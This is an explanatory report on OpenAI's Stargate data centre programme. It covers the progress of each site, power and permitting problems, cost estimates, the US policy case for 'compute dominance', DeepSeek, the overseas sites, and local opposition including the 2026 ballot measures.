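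| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | 1.75 GW | None by July 2026 | On-site gas, through fuel cells | Oracle | End of 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | 0.86 GW | None by July 2026 | Mostly new generation and storage | SoftBank | End of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | No estimate | None by April 2026 | Grid | Oracle | End of 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | 0.99 GW | None by May 2026 | Grid | Oracle | End of 2028 |
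| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | No estimate | None by April 2026 | Grid | SoftBank | Unknown |
| Pike County, Ohio | About 10 GW | About 8 GW | None | Grid, with new gas plants | Not disclosed | 2028 to 2032 |

The repeated date of late 2028 reflects Epoch AI's method of estimation more than coordination between the sites. For Milam County, Epoch AI estimated the start of 2028 from similar projects, then added a year for likely delays. It did much the same for New Mexico and Michigan. Only Shackelford County has a date for each of its ten buildings, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* forecasts that the first will be working in August 2027.

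SoftBank's two sites are the furthest behind the companies' projections. In September 2025 the companies wrote that Milam County and Lordstown could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months, or by March 2027, and that Lordstown was on track to operate in 2026. By April 2026, Epoch AI could see some cleared land in Lordstown but no large data centre under construction. SoftBank and the manufacturer Foxconn were using the site mainly to make servers and other equipment.

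### Permits, pipelines and neighbours

Stargate's developers are building 6.8 GW of their own generation, according to Cleanview. Generating power on site means that problems with fuel supply or air permits could also disrupt the projects.

Project Jupiter, the campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, has had difficulty securing fuel. It is to run on up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which make electricity from natural gas without burning it. In March 2026 the state's Land Office blocked a pipeline that would have delivered the gas. Environmental groups then asked the federal energy regulator to allow more time for public comment, which Cleanview thinks could delay the project by years. Construction has continued, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes structural work on the main buildings in June.

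Texas stopped approving permits for data centres' gas plants for about two months in the autumn of 2026. Thomas (2026) reports in *Texas Clears the Way* that approvals resumed in mid-November, and that on the 19th the state let the energy company VoltaGrid install 620 gas engines in Shackelford County, with a capacity of 2,582 megawatts. VoltaGrid's earlier permit, for 709 megawatts, had covered less than half of what the campus needs. The timing mattered because the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January, had promised to pause data centre permits but has said she cannot stop projects that already have them.

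Lordstown banned future data centres. Residents of Saline Township, Michigan, have fought the campus there. OpenAI and its partners have offered $10 million for a local recreation centre and predict $1 billion in tax revenue over the lease term.

Abilene has lived with the trade-off the longest. *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters* (Goldman, 2025), reported from the site in September 2025, noted local worries about tax breaks, air quality and how few of the jobs would last. A year later, *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (Hunt and McAfee, 2026) reported that the data centres had set off a housing crisis in the city and some residents were wondering when the benefits would come.

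The developers' own numbers partly support the worry about jobs. OpenAI expects the Pike County campus to create 35,000 construction jobs over six years but only 2,500 long-term ones. For Project Jupiter, a county presentation listed 2,500 construction jobs and 800 permanent ones.

### What the seven sites would cost

Epoch AI's cost estimates can be used to check the plans against the $500 billion. *OpenAI Stargate Milam* gives a capital cost of $32.5 billion for 0.857 gigawatts of IT power and 1.2 gigawatts of facility power, or about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power and $27 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

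The seven sites that predate the Pike County lease add up to 9.6 GW of facility power, counting Lordstown at its upper limit of 0.3 GW. At $27.1 billion per gigawatt they would cost about $260 billion, a little over half of the promised sum. (Multiplying the same 9.6 GW by the price for IT power would give $364 billion, which is why the two measures have to stay apart.)

Epoch AI's cost estimates for five of the seven sites total $220 billion. Adding Wisconsin and Lordstown at the Milam County rate gives $264 billion. This total is little more than a check on the arithmetic, because Epoch AI evidently used the same rate for all five sites. Each estimate comes to almost exactly $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

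Using one price per gigawatt for every site probably leaves out part of the cost of on-site power, since Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* lists the same price for a grid-connected site as the Abilene entry does for one with its own gas plant. Cleanview reports that a data centre building without chips normally costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt, while Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, told Stanford students that his company's cost $19.2 billion with the gas plants included. Applying the whole difference to Abilene, Shackelford County and New Mexico would add at most about $55 billion, bringing the total to about $315 billion.

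The assumed price per gigawatt affects the total more than any of these adjustments. Industry executives told Reuters that a gigawatt can cost around $50 billion. At that price, the seven sites would cost $480 billion, very close to the promise, if the executives meant facility power, or about $350 billion if they meant IT power.

These figures cover building and equipping the sites, but not electricity, staff, interest on the debt or replacement chips. Most of these costs are still to come. Abilene, the only site with working computers in Epoch AI's estimates, accounts for $31.2 billion, or about 6 per cent of $500 billion.

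At Epoch AI's rate per gigawatt, the Pike County campus, with 8 GW of IT power, would cost roughly $300 billion and take the whole programme past $500 billion. But the four years promised at the White House end in January 2029, and OpenAI expects only the first tenth of the campus in 2028.

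## How Stargate came to stand for American dominance in computing power

At the White House, Trump told reporters to "put that name down in your books" because they would hear a lot about Stargate. The name did become well known, although the company behind it never got going. Trump's officials and OpenAI both believed that the country with the most computing power will lead in AI, so the government should remove obstacles to building it. Stargate became the best-known example of this view, which can be called compute dominance, though officials usually spoke of "AI dominance".

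### The argument

No one at the ceremony set out the reasoning in full. Trump's remarks, OpenAI's papers and federal documents together supply four premises and a conclusion:

1. More computing power makes AI more capable.
2. The country with the most capable AI will gain lasting economic and military advantages.
3. China will gain them if the United States does not.
4. Slow permits and a shortage of electricity are holding American builders back.
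5. The government should therefore speed up the building of data centres and power plants at home.

When OpenAI explained its lease in Pike County, it wrote that data centres, chips, power and networks "allow us to develop more capable systems".

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with the second premise, that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and reap economic and military benefits. An ecosystem includes models and applications as well as data centres, so the claim covers more than computing power. The plan's introduction compares the contest to the space race but gives no reason why an early lead would last.

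Trump believed that Stargate's money would otherwise have gone to China. Shortly before the ceremony, OpenAI had similarly warned in a policy paper that Chinese-backed projects could get the $175 billion in global funds it estimated was waiting to be invested in AI, according to THE Journal's *Tech Giants Launch $100 Billion National AI Infrastructure Project* (2025). By June, OpenAI (2025) was describing a contest between democratic AI and a China "advancing its autocratic version of AI".

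In support of the fourth premise, OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity* reported that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51. It called the difference an "electron gap" and asked for 100 gigawatts of new American capacity a year, about twice the 2024 figure. But the official summary of *America's AI Action Plan* calls the United States the world leader in data centre construction, computing hardware and models. America evidently got ahead while adding about an eighth as much capacity as China, so chips and expertise have probably mattered more than electricity so far. Electricity could still become the tighter limit, since developers already wait years for grid connections and turbines.

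OpenAI also made an economic case, telling the White House science office in October 2025 that the first $1 trillion spent on AI infrastructure could add more than 5 per cent to GDP growth over three years (OpenAI, 2025). That figure comes from an internal analysis by OpenAI, which would use many of the data centres.

### From the ceremony to the Action Plan

On 20 January, the day before the ceremony, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, as CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records. Biden had required developers whose models posed serious risks to share their safety test results with the government, according to Scientific American's *Here's What's in 'Stargate'*. The energy emergency Trump declared the same day was also partly about AI, since he cited the need to power "the next generation of technology".

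Two days after the ceremony, Trump signed an executive order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write a plan for doing so. It does not mention Stargate or data centres.

The plan, published on 23 July, made infrastructure one of its three parts, under the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!" The White House proposed exempting data centres from full environmental reviews where possible, opening federal land to them and keeping existing power stations from closing too early. It also wanted to keep foreign adversaries' technology out of the data centres.

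Trump signed a second order that day, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). It revoked Biden's order of 14 January 2025, which had offered federal land for data centres. Trump had told a reporter in the Roosevelt Room that he would keep Biden's order.

Trump kept most of Biden's idea. Biden had also called domestic AI infrastructure a matter of national security and promised, in his *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025), that "We will not let America be out-built". The two presidents differed mainly over what developers had to do in return.

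| | Biden's order, 14 January 2025 | Trump's order, 23 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Defense and Energy department sites | Interior and Energy department sites, and military bases |
| Electricity | New clean power to match all of a site's demand | Gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other steady sources |
| Costs | Developers pay for everything | Loans, grants and tax incentives are possible |
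| AI models | Developers assess the security risks of models built on the site | No such duty |
| Environmental review | Faster, with some exemptions | More exemptions, and federal aid below half of a project's cost normally triggers no review |

### What the government did for Stargate

The government first contributed by holding the ceremony, which gave a private plan the president's endorsement. There is little sign that Trump issued the emergency declarations he promised there. In July 2025, the White House listed what he had done to speed up infrastructure, and the list included only one emergency declaration, issued on 20 January, before he made the promise. Trump was still citing that declaration in March 2026. His administration mostly helped through ordinary leases and permits.

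The clearest example is Pike County, where the former uranium plant was on a list of 16 federal sites that the Department of Energy considered suitable for data centres (Newsday, 2026). In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that it was leasing the land to an affiliate of SB Energy, which also agreed to pay for a faster clean-up. In June the Permitting Council (2026) admitted the campus to FAST-41, a federal programme that coordinates agencies' reviews and publishes a timetable for them. The campus was the first project in the programme's category for high-performance computing.

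Biden's lease terms would have made this campus difficult to build, because most of its new power is to come from gas. Otherwise it is close to what he proposed, with a private developer building on Energy Department land at its own expense.

The federal government did not fund Stargate in January 2025, and no federal grant or loan to its developers since then is publicly known. The July order directed the Commerce Department to set up financial support for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts or cost at least $500 million, and nearly every Stargate site is large enough to qualify. The closest thing to public funding is the gas plant planned for Pike County, which the government will own but Japan is paying for.

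### Cheaper models from China

DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model soon cast doubt on the first premise. The Chinese company released it on 20 January 2025, the day before the ceremony, and it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests. DeepSeek estimated that renting chips for the final training run of R1's base model would cost about $5.6 million, a tiny fraction of Stargate's $500 billion. A week after the release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day as investors wondered whether AI needed so many chips.

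The $5.6 million left out earlier experiments, staff and the purchase of the chips, so it understated what the model cost to develop. Nadella gave a more general reply that week when he cited the Jevons paradox. It is named after a nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. By the same reasoning, if AI becomes cheaper, people will use more of it, and total demand for compute can rise.

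OpenAI's plans have followed that pattern, since it has leased far more capacity than it announced in 2025. But the reply is about demand, and DeepSeek's result also counted against the second premise. If a rival can come close with much less compute, the biggest builder may hold its lead only briefly. In July 2025 Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote in CNAS's *Noteworthy* that Chinese open-weight models were beating American ones in both capability and usage. He was comparing only models that anyone can download, which left out OpenAI's best systems.

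American developers can also adopt DeepSeek's more efficient methods and use them on more chips. Computing power therefore still gives an advantage, but DeepSeek made it much harder to argue that the advantage lasts.

### Abu Dhabi's money and the sites abroad

Trump had said of AI that "we want to keep it in this country". Yet one of Stargate's four funders, MGX, was from Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI soon used the name for sites overseas. In May 2025 it announced Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, followed by Stargate Norway in July and Stargate UK in September.

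The British project was small. OpenAI was considering up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later, according to Munene's *OpenAI Reshapes Compute Team as Three Executives Exit and Stargate UK Pauses*. OpenAI's agreement with the British government was not binding, and the company has said it is still exploring the paused project.

Foreign money fits the argument well enough, because American officials would rather see $175 billion invested in Texas than in China. The overseas sites need a different defence. Under the Action Plan, allies should build on American chips and models so that they do not turn to Chinese ones. Janet Egan of CNAS describes this as a deliberate change. Biden had tried to protect the American lead by restricting chip exports around the world, while Trump dropped those rules and announced large AI deals with Gulf states.

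For Abu Dhabi, this defence makes dominance depend on who designed the computers, whereas at the ceremony it had depended on where they were. Another problem, according to Egan's colleague Vivek Chilukuri, is that publicly seeking "dominance" makes it harder to persuade allies to depend on American technology. Some already worried about relying on American cloud companies, he wrote, and feared that Washington would use that reliance against them as it had used trade.

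### Safety and concentration of power

Racing can also make AI less safe. A developer that believes a rival is close behind has a reason to shorten its tests, and a government that believes this has a reason not to require them. Trump's early actions lend this some support, since within six months he had revoked both Biden's rule on sharing test results and the requirement to assess models built on federal land.

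Supporters of the race reply that a Chinese lead would be more dangerous and that safety work continues. The Action Plan does call for research into how AI systems work and how to control them, and for government evaluations of the most advanced models for national security risks. But the premises behind the race are no reason to drop the earlier duties, since Biden accepted nearly all of those premises and still attached safety conditions to his offer of land.

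The same build-out could leave a few companies in control of AI. Chilukuri warned of compute "haves" and "have nots", with large firms as gatekeepers. The White House acknowledged that startups and academics often cannot afford the long contracts cloud companies demand, and proposed a market in which they could buy computing power as traders buy commodities. It also backed a public programme that gives researchers access to privately owned computers. Neither would do much to offset Stargate, whose data centres are for a single customer. Biden had wanted some of the capacity on federal sites to go to small businesses and startups.

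### The Foxconn precedent

Trump had held a similar ceremony in July 2017, when he hosted Terry Gou, chairman of the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn, at the White House to announce a $10 billion factory in Wisconsin with up to 13,000 jobs. In 2021 Foxconn and the state cut the plan to $672 million and 1,454 jobs.

The factory shrank by more than nine-tenths, but by then its announcement had let a new president show that he was bringing industry home and had earned the company his goodwill. Stargate's announcement also gave Trump credit for large sums and job numbers before the partners had settled the contracts.

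The comparison with Foxconn fits the joint venture much better than the data centres, because Crusoe and Oracle built the one in Abilene. Wisconsin also offered Foxconn close to $3 billion in tax credits, whereas the federal government promised Stargate no money. Microsoft has since built a data centre in Mount Pleasant on land once meant for Foxconn. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's figures, shows 369 megawatts running there and lists OpenAI as a likely user.

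### Electricity bills and the 2026 elections

The politics of Stargate changed as its data centres were built. Objections to data centres were already familiar the day after the ceremony. Mandy DeRoche of the environmental law group Earthjustice told Scientific American that demand from data centres had raised electricity rates in many places, and Just Security noted that some communities were resisting the centres.

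By March 2026 Trump was worried about this too. He brought OpenAI, Oracle, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI to a meeting on electricity bills, where they signed a "ratepayer protection pledge". He said data centres "need some PR help" because people expected them to raise prices, according to the transcript that Senate Democrats published as *President Trump Delivers Remarks at an Energy Ratepayer Protection Roundtable* (2026).

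The companies made five commitments:

- to provide or pay for all the electricity their AI projects need;
- to pay for the necessary upgrades to power lines and other equipment;
- to accept separate rates, and pay for the capacity even if they do not use it;
- to invest in jobs and training near their sites;
- to supply backup power to local grids during shortages.

The first two largely restore what Biden had required of developers on federal land, but they are part of a pledge and also cover private land. In Pike County, SB Energy has agreed to pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission equipment, which the Department of Energy presents as an example of the pledge being carried out. Trump went further, predicting that household bills would fall. He also linked the pledge to the contest with China, saying that America would be "dominant" in AI without families having to pay for it.

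The public was not persuaded. AIAIAI.FYI reports that 71 per cent of American adults told Gallup that month that they opposed AI data centres in their local area. It also cites a Pew survey from July and August in which 54 per cent said data centres were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39 per cent in January. Neither question was about China or American leadership. People can want the United States to win the AI race and still oppose a gas-powered campus nearby, but that opposition still harms a programme that needs dozens of local approvals.

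On 3 November voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers* (Capital B, 2026). Candidates who favoured moratoriums or stricter conditions also won races in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. OpenAI's largest Stargate sites are in Texas and Ohio.

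OpenAI's executives met the next day to discuss whether to revise their 2027 forecast for computing capacity, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). They announced no cuts or delays. The elections may matter more for later years, since the Pike County campus and Project Camellia, a 3.2-gigawatt project in Georgia, are expected to receive their first power in 2028.

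On 5 November OpenAI published *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*, which contained promises to the communities that host data centres and proposals for new rules. The company now called data centres "compute campuses", as Combs (2026) noted in *OpenAI promises to listen to communities on data centres after election result*. Hale (2026) had written about the new name the day before polling, in *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'*, so it was not a reaction to the vote. OpenAI had also left the name Stargate out of its August post about Pike County, the largest campus of all.

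OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of power and related infrastructure, publish figures for water and electricity use, and carry out noise studies. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026) reports that the promise to pay applies to future campuses that OpenAI owns and operates. OpenAI is a tenant in Abilene and will be one in Pike County, where it has made a separate promise about costs. At most of the sites that made Stargate famous, residents will have to rely on the owners, or on industry-wide rules that OpenAI has proposed but no government has yet adopted.
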